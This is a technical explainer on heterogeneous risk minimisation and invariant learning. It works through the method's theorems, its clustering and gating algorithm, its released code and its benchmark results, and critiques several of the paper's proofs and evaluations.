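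$$S=\arg\max_{\Phi\in\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}}} I(Y;\Phi),\qquad I(Y;\Phi)=H[Y]-H[Y\mid\Phi].$$

The maximisation matters because useless representations can also be invariant. For example, a constant representation is invariant whenever all environments have the same proportion of each label.

Both definitions come from work with known environments. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) looked for the parts of a review that are most informative about a score, subject to the invariance constraint. Remarks about palate can help predict the score for smell, but that relation varies between environments, so the constraint excludes them. In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) allowed any function of the input instead of a selection of its parts, and asked when the maximal invariant predictor has the lowest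 worst-case risk.

### The worst-case guarantee

Formally, HRM's assumptions about the invariant features $\Phi^*$ are

$$P^e(Y\mid\Phi^*)=P^{e'}(Y\mid\Phi^*)\ \text{ for all } e,e',\qquad Y=f(\Phi^*)+\epsilon,\quad \epsilon\perp X.$$

The left-hand condition is invariance and the right-hand one is sufficiency. The rest of the input is $\Psi^*$, which together with $\Phi^*$ determines $X$. The relation between $\Psi^*$ and the label, $P^e(Y\mid\Psi^*)$, can change arbitrarily across environments.

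Theorem 2.1 of Liu and colleagues contains the worst-case guarantee for $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi^*]$ and also states that $\Phi^*$ is the maximal invariant predictor. That $\Phi^*$ is maximal follows from sufficiency, since no other feature can add information about the label. To prove the guarantee, take any predictor $h$ that uses both $\Phi^*$ and $\Psi^*$, and any environment $e$. Now construct another environment $e'$ with the density

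$$Q(\Phi,\Psi,Y)=P^e(\Phi,Y)\,Q(\Psi).$$

In $e'$, the invariant features and the label keep their joint distribution from $e$, but the variant features become noise independent of both. For any fixed value of that noise, $h$ is a function of $\Phi^*$ alone, so it cannot do better than $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi^*]$ under squared error or cross-entropy. The invariant predictor ignores $\Psi^*$, so it has the same risk in $e'$ as in $e$. Therefore, whatever risk the invariant predictor has in an environment $e$, $h$ has at least that much in the corresponding $e'$.

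This proof uses the arbitrary-change assumption only once, to ensure that $e'$ is a possible environment, but the guarantee depends on it. If colour agreed with the label at least 80% of the time in every possible version of Colored MNIST, as it does in the two training environments, the colour rule would beat the invariant shape rule even in the worst case.

The proof also works if each environment has a counterpart in which the correlations vanish rather than reverse. Koyama and Yamaguchi prove the result under a weaker requirement of this sort, the *controllability condition*. Every environment must have a counterpart in which the invariant features have the same distribution and the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. A studio could reproduce the wind and lighting, which affect the dog's appearance, and put a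 green screen behind it. If the possible environments include such studios, a predictor based on the animal's appearance is optimal. If every animal is photographed in its natural habitat, the predictor should also use the background. If complete darkness is a possible environment, even the animal's appearance is no longer invariant.

An older theorem has the same dependence. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) assume that the label has the same relation to some subset of the input variables in every task. They prove that regression on that subset is optimal in the worst case over all distributions that preserve the relation. They note that researchers can use training data to test whether the relation holds across the training tasks, but not whether it will hold in a new one. They also give a Gaussian example in which a variant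 feature equals $\gamma Y$ plus noise and $\gamma$ differs between tasks. The invariant predictor always has a lower average loss than regression on the pooled data if $\gamma$ averages zero, but if $\gamma$ has a nonzero mean, the proof requires the differences between tasks to be large enough.

Using all the stable information can also increase a predictor's error in some environments, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*. They study predictors that treat a changeable feature $M$ as if somebody had set its value independently of the label. Suppose that 20% of labels are 1. When $M=0$, another feature $Z$ is independent of the label. When $M=1$, $Z$ equals 1 for every example with label 1 and for a quarter of those with label 0. A predictor that makes full use of these stable relationships outputs 0.2 when $M=0$. When $M=1$, it outputs 0.5 if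 $Z=1$ and 0 otherwise. In an environment where $M=1$ for label 0 and $M=0$ for label 1, its squared error is 0.178, while always predicting 0.2 gives 0.16 in every environment. The proof of Theorem 2.1 does not cover this predictor, because the predictor's risk depends on how $M$ relates to the label.

### What the training environments fail to rule out

A learner sees only the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, not all possible ones. Theorem 2.2 of Liu and colleagues states that

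$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}}\subseteq\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}_{tr}}.$$

A representation that is invariant across all environments is also invariant across any subset of them. But features that are invariant across the training environments can vary in other environments, and the maximal invariant predictor will still use them.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cats and dogs. Each photograph has three features: the animal, the background (grass or water) and the photographer's signature (Irma or Eric). The table lists their six environments, with two columns of probabilities calculated assuming equal numbers of cats and dogs.

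| Environment | Cats | Dogs | Chance of dog, given grass | Chance of dog, given Eric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | Water, Irma | Grass, Eric | 100% | 100% |
| $e_2$ | Grass, Eric | Water, Irma | 0% | 0% |
| $e_3$ | Water, Eric | Grass, Irma | 100% | 0% |
| $e_4$ | Grass, Irma | Water, Eric | 0% | 100% |
| $e_5$ | 90% from $e_1$, 10% from $e_2$ | Same mixture | 90% | 90% |
| $e_6$ | 90% from $e_3$, 10% from $e_4$ | Same mixture | 90% | 10% |

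Suppose the training environments are $e_5$ and $e_6$. The signature reverses its meaning between them, so a learner can reject it. Grass means a 90% chance of a dog in both, so the learner cannot reject the background. The entropies lead to the same conclusion. If the two environments are equally large, the entropy of the label given the signature is 1 bit, and it falls to 0.47 bits when the environment is also known. Given the background, it is 0.47 bits whether or not the environment is known. Splitting $e_5$ into $e_1$ and $e_2$, and $e_6$ into $e_3$ and $e_4$, lets the learner reject the background too, because grass then means a dog with certainty in two environments and a cat with certainty in the other two.

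Liu and colleagues conclude that the invariance set consists of functions of the animal and background before the split, and of the animal alone after it. This does not follow from their definition. The animal determines the class, so once the animal is known, the environment adds no information about the class. Any combination of features that includes the animal, such as animal plus signature, is therefore in the invariance set under every division. The example works if we test each feature on its own, or if the labels are noisy.

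In the noisy version, the animal in the photograph agrees with the label 80% of the time, while the background and signature follow the label as in the table. The maximal invariant predictor for $e_5$ and $e_6$ now uses both the animal and the background. It assigns the label "dog" a probability of 97% for a dog on grass but only 31% for a dog in water, because the background is the more reliable clue. It is right 90% of the time in both training environments and never right in $e_2$ or $e_4$. After the split, only the animal remains useful, and a predictor based on it is right 80% of the time in every environment.

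This repair breaks HRM's sufficiency condition, because the background now carries information about the label noise. The conflict is general, because if the noise were independent of the whole input in every environment, $P^e(Y\mid X)$ would equal $P^e(Y\mid\Phi^*)$ and be the same everywhere. The full input would then belong to the invariance set under any division, and ERM with unlimited data and a flexible enough model would already find the right predictor. Koyama and Yamaguchi's condition avoids this problem by requiring the other features to be uninformative only in a counterpart of each environment. In the noisy example, an equal mixture of $e_1$ to $e_4$ can serve as that counterpart. Counting the mixture as a possible environment does not change any predictor's worst-case risk, since an average cannot exceed its largest term.

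### Environments that add nothing

More environments do not necessarily help. Suppose a third collection of photographs has new signatures but again shows 90% of dogs on grass and 90% of cats in water. The predictor based on animal and background works there exactly as before, so the collection gives no reason to reject it. Liu and colleagues state the general result in their Theorem 2.3. Let $\hat\Phi$ be the current maximal invariant predictor. If a new environment has the same $P(Y\mid\hat\Phi)$ as the existing ones, adding it leaves the invariance set unchanged. In the proof, they simply state that such an environment cannot exclude any member of the set.

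Strictly speaking, this claim is too strong. Suppose a diagnosis depends on two tests, with a 40% chance of disease if only test A is positive and 80% if both are. In the existing clinics, half the patients with a positive A also have a positive B, so a positive A alone means a 60% chance of disease. In a new clinic, 90% of them have a positive B, and the chance is 76%. Test A alone is therefore no longer in the invariance set, although the relation between both tests and the disease has not changed. The maximal invariant predictor stays the same, provided that every other invariant representation is a function of it, as Koyama and Yamaguchi assume in their theorem. This is enough to support the practical lesson that a new environment helps only if the current predictor's relation to the label changes in it.

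In practice, the IRMv1 penalty can fail to rule out a spurious feature when the training environments are very similar, according to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025). The hand calculation for Colored MNIST shows why. With average products of colour and label of 0.6 and 0.8, a predictor equal to 0.7 times the colour has a squared gradient of 0.0049 in each environment. If the averages were 0.79 and 0.80, a predictor equal to 0.795 times the colour would have a squared gradient of 0.000016, about 300 times smaller.

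Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, turn this into a condition on the diversity of environments. In their linear Gaussian model, the variant features in environment $e$ equal a vector $\mu_e$ times $Y$, plus noise. If all the $\mu_e$ are equal, a learner cannot identify the invariant features from any amount of data. If the differences between the $\mu_e$ span every direction of the variant features, the learner can identify the invariant features, except in special cases where effects cancel exactly. With $E$ environments there are at most $E-1$ independent differences, so this condition requires more environments than variant dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same count for IRM. The condition is not necessary, and fewer environments can be enough if the variation has a simpler structure.

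Larger differences between environments also help the learner. When these differences cover all directions adequately, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how far the environments move the variant features. In simulations, the method correctly selected 20% of the invariant features when $\gamma$ was 0.1 and 100% when it was 0.6.

The evidence from real images is weaker. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 74% in the setting that Zhou and colleagues call low-diversity and 86% in the high-diversity one. But ERM, which doesn't use environments, improved from 68% to 84%. The high-diversity setting also had a weaker spurious correlation, which could explain most of the gain.

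### The smallest invariance set

Liu and colleagues define HRM's problem as generating environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ with the smallest $|\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}_{tr}}|$ from pooled data without environment labels, and learning an invariant model from them. "Smallest" is meant loosely, because an invariance set usually has infinitely many members. One set counts as smaller than another if it excludes more variant features. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes the task as making $P(Y\mid\Psi^*)$ vary as much as possible between environments.

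A useful division must expose the variant features while leaving $\Phi^*$ invariant, so the smallest set, taken literally, is the wrong target. Suppose we put every photograph labelled "dog" in one environment and every photograph labelled "cat" in the other. The relation between background and label then varies as much as it can, but if the labels are noisy, so does the relation between animal and label. A photograph of a dog has a 100% chance of the label "dog" in one environment and no chance in the other, so the division excludes the animal as well as the background.

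Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) propose two criteria for this in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* They assume that the invariant and spurious features are independent of each other once the label is known. Their *falsity exposure* criterion requires that any function of the spurious features with the same relation to the label in every group carry no information about the label. The division into $e_5$ and $e_6$ fails this test because the background has the same relation to the label in both groups and is informative about it.

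The other criterion, *label balance*, requires every group to have the same proportion of each label. Bayes' rule explains why. For two labels and a group $g$ formed from the spurious features and the label,

$$\frac{P(Y=0\mid\Phi^*,g)}{P(Y=1\mid\Phi^*,g)}=\frac{P(\Phi^*\mid Y=0)}{P(\Phi^*\mid Y=1)}\cdot\frac{P(Y=0\mid g)}{P(Y=1\mid g)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the same in every group, so an invariant feature looks variant whenever the second factor differs between groups. Chen and colleagues applied the division method of Creager and colleagues to MultiNLI and found 2.87 examples of label 0 for each example of label 1 in one group, and 0.17 in the other. With those ratios, a feature value that triples the odds of label 0 would give that label a probability of 90% in the first group and 34% in the second. They correct for this by weighting each example by $P(y)/P(y\mid g)$. They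 also note that HRM's clustering by $P(Y\mid\Psi)$ does not guarantee label balance.

Chen and colleagues tested both criteria on a version of MNIST with two spurious features, colour and a patch, on which a predictor based on shape can reach about 75% accuracy. Dividing the images by whether the stronger spurious feature agrees with the label exposes that feature as unreliable but leaves the weaker one looking stable. With settings chosen on data like the test data, IRM reached 63.9% with this division, compared with 54.5% for ERM. IRM reached 70.2% with balanced groups within which neither spurious feature predicted the label, and 59.4% when the researchers deliberately distorted the balancing weights. With settings chosen on data like the training data, IRM reached 50.7% with the simple division, no better than ERM's 50.6%, but still reached 61.1% with the balanced groups. These results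 support both criteria, but the groups were built using the true spurious features, which a learner would not normally know.

### The circular dependency

HRM has to work without being given the variant features $\Psi^*$. It needs them to generate useful environments, because their relation to the label should differ between environments. But it can't distinguish variant features from invariant ones without already having environments in which to compare them.

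In the noisy photographs, the feature a learner keeps depends on the starting point. Suppose we pool $e_5$ and $e_6$ and divide the photographs by whether the background matches the label. One group contains the photographs from $e_1$ and $e_3$, and the other contains those from $e_2$ and $e_4$. The background's relationship to the label reverses between the groups, while the animal agrees with the label 80% of the time in both, so a learner keeps the animal. If we instead divide the photographs by whether the animal matches the label, the animal's relationship to the label reverses and the background agrees with the label 90% of the time in both groups. The same learner would then keep the background and discard the animal. Both divisions have balanced labels, and we cannot always tell from the inputs and labels alone which division is right.

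Liu and colleagues argue that finding environments and learning the predictor can also improve each other. Better environments exclude more variant features from the predictor, which makes those features easier to identify and so leads to better environments. HRM therefore alternates between the two tasks, starting from a rough division of the data based on the whole input.

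## The heterogeneous risk minimisation algorithm

HRM works on inputs made of $d$ separate measurements, such as the columns of a table. Liu and colleagues assume that every column belongs either to the invariant features $\Phi^*$ or to the variant features $\Psi^*$. Learning an invariant representation then amounts to choosing columns, and a mask $M$ with one entry per column records the choice:

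$$\Phi(X)=M\odot X,\qquad \Psi(X)=(1-M)\odot X,\qquad M\in\{0,1\}^d.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the cats and dogs example, where the columns are the animal, the background and the signature, the correct mask is $(1,0,0)$. Since $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are complements, choosing which features to keep also determines which to reject.

One round of the algorithm has four steps.

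1. Fit $K$ regressions of the label on the rejected features $\Psi$, and work out how likely each example is to belong to each regression.
2. Place every example in one of $K$ environments at random, using those probabilities.
3. Train a predictor on these environments, with a penalty on relations that change between them and a gate on each feature that training can open or close.
4. Take the features whose gates have closed as the new $\Psi$, and go back to step 1.

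Before the first round no feature has been rejected, so HRM starts with $\Psi=X$.

### Clustering examples by a relation

Most clustering methods group examples whose inputs are similar. HRM groups examples whose labels depend on $\Psi$ in the same way, so the centre of each cluster is a regression function. In cluster $j$, the label follows a normal distribution around $f_{\Theta_j}(\Psi)$, where $\Theta_j$ are the regression's parameters:

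$$h_j(\psi,y)=\frac{e^{-u_j^2/2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad u_j=\frac{y-f_{\Theta_j}(\psi)}{\sigma}.$$

The number $u_j$ is the label's distance from the regression, measured in units of the spread $\sigma$.

The model of the pooled data is a mixture of these $K$ clusters with weights $q_j$ that add up to 1. Liu and colleagues look for the mixture with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed data, which is the same as maximising the likelihood:

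$$\max_{\Theta,q}\ \sum_{i=1}^N\log p(y_i\mid\psi_i),\qquad p(y\mid\psi)=\sum_{j=1}^K q_j\,h_j(\psi,y).$$

They do this with *expectation–maximisation* (EM), a standard procedure that alternates between two calculations. The expectation step computes the probability that example $i$ belongs to cluster $j$, given the current regressions and weights:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{q_j\,h_j(\psi_i,y_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^K q_k\,h_k(\psi_i,y_i)}.$$

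The maximisation step sets each $q_j$ to the average of $r_{ij}$ over all examples and refits each regression by least squares, weighting example $i$ by $r_{ij}$. When EM stops, HRM draws each example's environment from its final probabilities.

Suppose there is one rejected feature and two clusters, with centres $y=\psi$ and $y=-\psi$ and weights 0.95 and 0.05. An example with $\psi=1$ and $y=-1$ lies on the minority line and 2 units from the majority line. With $\sigma=1$, cancelling the common factor leaves a majority term of $0.95\times e^{-2}=0.129$ and a minority term of 0.05, so the example has only a 28% chance of joining the minority environment. With $\sigma=0.5$, the majority term falls to $0.95\times e^{-8}=0.0003$, and the chance rises to over 99%.

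The choice of $\sigma$ can even determine whether a minority cluster disappears. Suppose there are 100 examples like this one and 1,900 at $\psi=1$, $y=1$. With $\sigma=1$, the minority cluster receives an expected 28 of the 100 and 13 of the 1,900, so the maximisation step cuts its weight from 5% to 2.1%. Repeating the calculation with the two centres fixed shrinks the weight towards zero. With $\sigma=0.5$, the weight stays at about 5%. The paper's optimisation adjusts only $\Theta$ and $q$, so the user has to set $\sigma$.

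A small $\sigma$ can also cause problems. If all the data follow a single line and $\sigma$ is smaller than the real noise, two parallel regressions, one above the line and one below it, fit better than one. Each example's environment then depends on the noise in its label, and even an invariant feature has a different relation to the label in the two environments. A small $\sigma$ also doesn't help assign examples near the point where the regressions cross. At $\psi=0.1$ and $y=-0.1$, the chance of joining the minority environment is 5.4% with $\sigma=0.5$, barely above the 5% given by the weights alone.

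### Gates on the features

The predictor has to choose features as well as fit them. Searching over masks of zeros and ones makes training erratic, so HRM replaces each entry of the mask with a *stochastic gate*, a random number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the feature:

$$m_i=\max\{0,\min\{1,\mu_i+\epsilon\}\},\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\tau^2).$$

Training adjusts $\mu_i$, while the noise level $\tau$ stays fixed. The design comes from *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), which replaced the logistic noise of earlier gates with Gaussian noise. Logistic noise has heavier tails, which often made the selected features differ between runs.

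The probability that a gate is open at all is $\mathrm{CDF}(\mu_i/\tau)$, where CDF is the standard normal distribution function. With $\tau=0.1$, a gate with $\mu_i=0.1$ is open 84% of the time and a gate with $\mu_i=-0.1$ is open 16% of the time. These probabilities add up to the expected number of open gates, which gives a smooth cost for using features. The loss in environment $e$ is

$$\mathcal{L}^e(\theta,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\theta;(M\odot X,Y))\mid e\bigr]+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^d\mathrm{CDF}(\mu_i/\tau),$$

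and the full training objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_e[\mathcal{L}^e(\theta,\mu)]+\lambda\,\mathrm{trace}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}_e(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}^e)\bigr).$$

The expectation in $\mathcal{L}^e$ is over the examples in environment $e$ and the random gates. The penalty for each open gate is $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the invariance penalty. For linear models, Liu and colleagues approximate the invariance penalty by $\|\mathrm{Var}_e(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}^e)\odot M\|^2$, which ignores features whose gates are closed.

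### The penalty on gradient variance

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}^e$ determines how training on environment $e$ would change the predictor's parameters. If the predictor relies on a relation that differs between environments, their gradients point in different directions. The penalty measures this difference by taking the variance of each parameter's gradient across environments and summing over all parameters.

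Koyama and Yamaguchi derived it from the definition of invariance. They model the best predictor for one environment as a small gradient step of size $\eta$ away from a shared $\theta$, and the best pooled predictor as a step along the average gradient. With these substitutions,

$$\mathbb{E}_e\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid\Phi,e)\,\|\,P(Y\mid\Phi)\bigr)\bigr]\approx\eta\,\mathrm{trace}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}_e(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}^e)\bigr),$$

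with an error of order $\eta^2$. The left-hand side is zero exactly when $\Phi$ is invariant. The step from left to right is loose, though, because it averages over the real data as if the one-step models had produced them. For two models whose parameters differ by an amount of order $\eta$, the true divergence is itself of order $\eta^2$.

A linear example from the same paper shows why HRM needs gates as well as the penalty. Let $X_1$ be standard normal, let $Y=X_1$ plus noise, and let $X_2=cY$ plus noise, where both noise terms have variance 1 and $c$ depends on the environment. The invariant predictor is $X_1$ with a weight of 1. The results below are for two equally large environments, one with $c=1$ and the other with $c=2$.

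- ERM gives both features a weight of 0.4. Its average squared error is 0.4 and its gradient variance is 0.8.
- With weights of 1 and 0, the average squared error is 1. The gradient for the weight on $X_2$ is −2 in one environment and −4 in the other, so even the correct predictor has a gradient variance of 1.
- With weights of 2 and 0, the gradient variance is zero, but the average squared error is 2.

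Koyama and Yamaguchi correct for this by taking one more gradient step after minimising the penalty, which halves the weight from 2 to the correct value of 1. They found the step size hard to train on images, so they set it to zero there. HRM leaves this step out of its objective and can rely on the gates instead. Once the gate on $X_2$ is closed, the predictor doesn't receive that feature, so the disagreement about its weight disappears and a weight of 1 on $X_1$ has no penalty.

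The gate closes only if $\lambda$ is large enough. If we ignore the penalty on open gates, a predictor that uses both features has the lower objective until $\lambda$ reaches about 12, because $X_2$ reduces the average error so much. This threshold depends on how the environments differ, so a value of $\lambda$ that works on one dataset may be far too small on another.

Explicit gates also identify the features HRM has rejected, which the clustering step needs as input. In Koyama and Yamaguchi's method, by contrast, the invariant features are only implicit in the network's parameters, and the researchers note that these features cannot be extracted afterwards.

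The penalty has had mixed results as a training objective. On Colored MNIST, Koyama and Yamaguchi's method had a lowest accuracy of 62.0% over a range of environments, compared with 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for ERM. On a linear classification task with five invariant and five variant features, its error was 50% with three training environments, 36% with five and 3% with ten. ERM's errors were 50%, 37% and 6%, so most of the improvement came from having more environments. In small batches the gradients vary by chance, and the penalty can't distinguish that variation from a difference between environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi therefore had to use all the data at every training step, which kept them from trying larger image datasets.

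### The released code

The code that Liu and colleagues released differs from the mathematics in the paper. The clustering program, *Frontend.py*, first assigns examples to clusters at random. It then alternates between fitting a regression to each cluster and moving each example to the cluster whose regression predicts it with the smallest absolute error. The program doesn't use membership probabilities, mixture weights or $\sigma$, so it doesn't penalise a cluster for being small, and it assigns an example near the crossing point entirely to one cluster.

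The regressions also use every feature in every round. A penalty on each coefficient, proportional to the probability that the feature's gate is open, discourages them from relying on features that the predictor has kept. The penalty is averaged over the features, so with ten features, a coefficient of 1 on a feature whose gate is fully open adds only 0.1 to the loss. The division may therefore still depend partly on invariant features.

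The program stops clustering when 250 or fewer examples change cluster in one pass. In the main simulation, 100 of the 2,000 training examples come from the minority, so clustering can stop while more examples than the whole minority are still changing cluster. The supplied settings use three clusters, although the data have two sources, and five rounds, each with a new random start. After the last round, the code fits ordinary least squares on the features the gates kept, so the final predictor is ERM on a subset of the features.

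### What the theorems prove

Theorem 4.1 states that, for given environments, the prediction step learns the maximal invariant predictor. According to the proof, this predictor minimises both parts of the objective because invariance makes the gradients agree and sufficiency makes the risk as low as possible.

The claim about gradients holds only at the right parameters. Suppose the label equals an invariant feature plus noise, and the feature has a variance of 1 in one environment and 4 in another. At a coefficient of 0.5, the gradients of the squared error are −1 and −4, even though the relation is the same in both environments. They agree at a coefficient of 1, where both are zero. If the model can't represent the true relation, there may be no coefficients at which the gradients agree. The claim about risk relies on the sufficiency condition. The theorem concerns the minimum of the objective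 for a mask of zeros and ones, but doesn't show that training with soft gates reaches it.

Theorem 4.2 is the justification for clustering on rejected features. For two environments $e_i$ and $e_j$, it states that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P^{e_i}(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P^{e_j}(Y\mid X)\bigr)\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P^{e_i}(Y\mid\Psi^*)\,\|\,P^{e_j}(Y\mid\Psi^*)\bigr).$$

In words, the environments look more different when we leave out the invariant features, so the cluster centres should be further apart and easier to find. The theorem needs an extra condition, Assumption 4.1:

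$$I^c_{i,j}(Y;\Phi^*\mid\Psi^*)\ge\max\bigl(I_i(Y;\Phi^*\mid\Psi^*),\,I_j(Y;\Phi^*\mid\Psi^*)\bigr).$$

The terms on the right measure how much $\Phi^*$ improves predictions based on $\Psi^*$ within a single environment. The term on the left measures the same improvement when the predictors are trained in one environment and tested in the other. The assumption is plausible, since invariant features should be most useful when the variant ones are misleading.

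However, the proof shows that the right side of the theorem minus the left side equals $I^c_{i,j}-I_i$. Assumption 4.1 states that this difference isn't negative, so the theorem restates the assumption. Under a strict reading of sufficiency, the assumption isn't needed, because $P^e(Y\mid X)$ is then the same in every environment and the left side of the theorem is zero.

Without sufficiency, the inequality can fail. For example, the animal might agree with a noisy label 80% of the time in each of two photograph collections, while the background agrees 80% of the time in one and 79% in the other. The animal and background might also tend to disagree with the label on the same photographs in one collection and on different photographs in the other. Clustering on the background would then miss a large difference between the collections, because it appears only when the two features are considered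 together.

Theorem 4.3 connects the two halves of the algorithm. If the environments have the same invariance set as all possible environments, the prediction step has the right optimum. In the other direction, if the predictor has found $\Phi^*$ and the pooled data include every possible environment, some division of the data both minimises the clustering objective and has that same invariance set. Requiring the data to include every possible environment is a strong condition for a method meant to work in environments missing from training.

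The proof of the second half takes the true environments as the clusters, because their mixture fits the pooled data perfectly. This requires that the $K$ regressions can represent the true relations, and that $\Psi^*$ has the same distribution in every environment, since the mixture weights $q_j$ do not depend on $\Psi$. The proof does not rule out other divisions that fit equally well. It therefore supports the main text's version of the theorem, that a division with the right invariance set exists, but not the stronger version in the appendix, that the learned environments will have that invariance set.

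Even in their strongest form, these results would show only that a correct solution is stable once the algorithm has either the correct division of the data or the correct mask, and HRM starts with neither. None of the theorems proves that a rough first division leads to a better mask, or that a better mask leads to a better division, so the evidence that the two improve each other comes from experiments.

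### Selection bias

In the main simulation, the label is a linear function of the invariant features plus the product of three of them and some noise. The models are linear, so none of them can fit the product exactly. In the version with ten features, *Selection_bias.py* generates five invariant features, one variant feature $v$ and four that are pure noise. All the variant feature's correlation with the label comes from discarding examples. An example survives with probability

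$$|r|^{-5\,|f(\Phi^*)-\mathrm{sign}(r)\,v|},$$

where $f(\Phi^*)$ is the label without its noise. A positive $r$ favours examples in which $v$ is close to $f(\Phi^*)$, and a negative $r$ favours those in which it is close to $-f(\Phi^*)$. At $r=2.3$, an example survives 66% of the time if $v$ differs from $f(\Phi^*)$ by 0.1, and 1.6% of the time if it differs by 1.

The training data contain 1,900 examples with a positive $r$ and 100 with $r=-1.1$, a much weaker correlation in the opposite direction. The ten test environments have $r$ values of $\pm1.7$, $\pm2.0$, $\pm2.3$, $\pm2.7$ and $\pm3.0$. The table lists the highest error in any test environment, averaged over ten runs. The DRO baseline uses a Wasserstein uncertainty set, and EIIL is the method of Creager and colleagues. Only IRM received the true environment labels.

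| Method | Training $r=1.5$ | Training $r=1.9$ | Training $r=2.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.524 | 0.608 | 0.690 |
| DRO | 0.516 | 0.625 | 0.746 |
| EIIL | 0.543 | 0.613 | 0.683 |
| IRM, true environments | 0.475 | 0.472 | 0.475 |
| HRM, one round | 0.511 | 0.577 | 0.596 |
| HRM | 0.462 | 0.465 | 0.463 |

As the correlation in the majority gets stronger, ERM's worst error rises by about a third, while HRM's hardly changes. When Liu and colleagues made the minority relatively smaller, by keeping it at 100 examples and increasing the majority from 900 to 3,900, ERM's worst error rose from 0.530 to 0.687, while HRM's stayed between 0.461 and 0.465. With 40 features, four of them biased, the worst errors were 0.719 for ERM, 0.540 for IRM and 0.482 for HRM.

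The gap between one round and the full algorithm is the best evidence that the feedback loop helps, because the two methods are otherwise identical. HRM's small lead over IRM is harder to interpret, because HRM removes features outright, which suits a simulation where the variant feature is a separate column, and the IRM baseline had no gates to do this. A fairer test of the inferred environments would give HRM's prediction step the true environments and compare the results.

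Liu and colleagues also measured how much the environments differed from each other, using Task2Vec, a method that summarises a dataset as a vector. The environments from the full algorithm differed more than those from one round, and Liu and colleagues describe them in their conference slides as even better than the true environments. But greater difference is weak evidence of quality, because a useless division by label alone would also produce very large differences.

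### Variant features caused by the label

In the other simulation, the label helps to produce the variant features:

$$\Psi^*=\theta_\psi Y+\text{noise}.$$

The invariant features come from several Gaussian clusters. The noise in $\Psi^*$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 in the first three clusters and between 3 and 15 in the others. Environments differ in their mix of clusters. Three environments are for training and seven for testing, and the variant features become less and less informative from the first environment to the last. The table gives errors in the first and last environments, both with nine invariant features and one variant feature and with five of each.

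| Method | 9 + 1, first training environment | 9 + 1, last test environment | 5 + 5, first training environment | 5 + 5, last test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.290 | 0.689 | 0.238 | 0.980 |
| DRO | 0.289 | 0.739 | 0.237 | 1.028 |
| EIIL | 0.075 | 1.884 | 0.043 | 3.512 |
| IRM, true environments | 0.306 | 0.392 | 0.287 | 0.504 |
| HRM, one round | 1.060 | 1.430 | 0.455 | 0.533 |
| HRM | 0.317 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.335 |

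The label noise has a size of 0.3, so HRM's errors are close to the lowest that the invariant features allow. ERM and EIIL get below that level in training only because they use the variant features, which increases their errors in the test environments. HRM has a higher error than ERM in the first training environment, as expected, because it ignores a feature that is useful there.

The one-round version did surprisingly badly with nine invariant features. Its error was higher than ERM's in all ten environments, and more than three times ERM's in the first training environment. A likely explanation is that the first division, made with all the features, led the predictor to reject invariant features that it needed. Later rounds recovered in this experiment, but HRM can begin from a very poor mask, and no theorem guarantees that it will recover from one on other data.

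### Insurance, income and house prices

Liu and colleagues then tried three tasks with real data.

In the insurance task, the models predict whether a person will buy car insurance from details such as the vehicle's age, past damage and the annual premium. Liu and colleagues created an artificial shift by selecting the data so that sex correlated with buying insurance in training, and reversing the correlation in testing, at five strengths. This resembles the selection-bias simulation, with one known column, sex, as the variant feature.

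The income task uses the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. Sex and race divide the data into ten environments. Liu and colleagues trained the models on 693 people from one environment and 200 from another, then tested them on all ten. They added no spurious correlation to the data, so the test is closer to what a user would face, although the training set is small.

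The models predicted house prices in King County, in the United States, from 17 variables, such as the number of bedrooms and the floor area. They were trained on houses built between 1900 and 1920 and tested on houses built in five later periods of about twenty years each. The relations between these variables and price may well change with a house's age, but the types of houses change too, so a gain could come from either.

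HRM had the best result in 16 of 18 test environments across the three tasks. ERM did well in training and much worse in testing, DRO was sometimes worse than ERM, and EIIL's results varied from task to task. HRM also beat IRM, which Liu and colleagues describe as having perfect environment labels. That description overstates the quality of the labels in the house-price task, where they made IRM's two environments by splitting the training period at 1910. Nothing suggests that prices depended on the features differently before and after that year, so HRM may have beaten IRM there because IRM's environments were poorly chosen. Other researchers later tested HRM on their own tasks in the paper that introduced ZIN.

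### Convergence, tuning and raw features

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the clustering step converges. They explain that such proofs usually rely on a distance between data points, but a relation between features and label is a property of many points together, so it gives no obvious distance between two of them.

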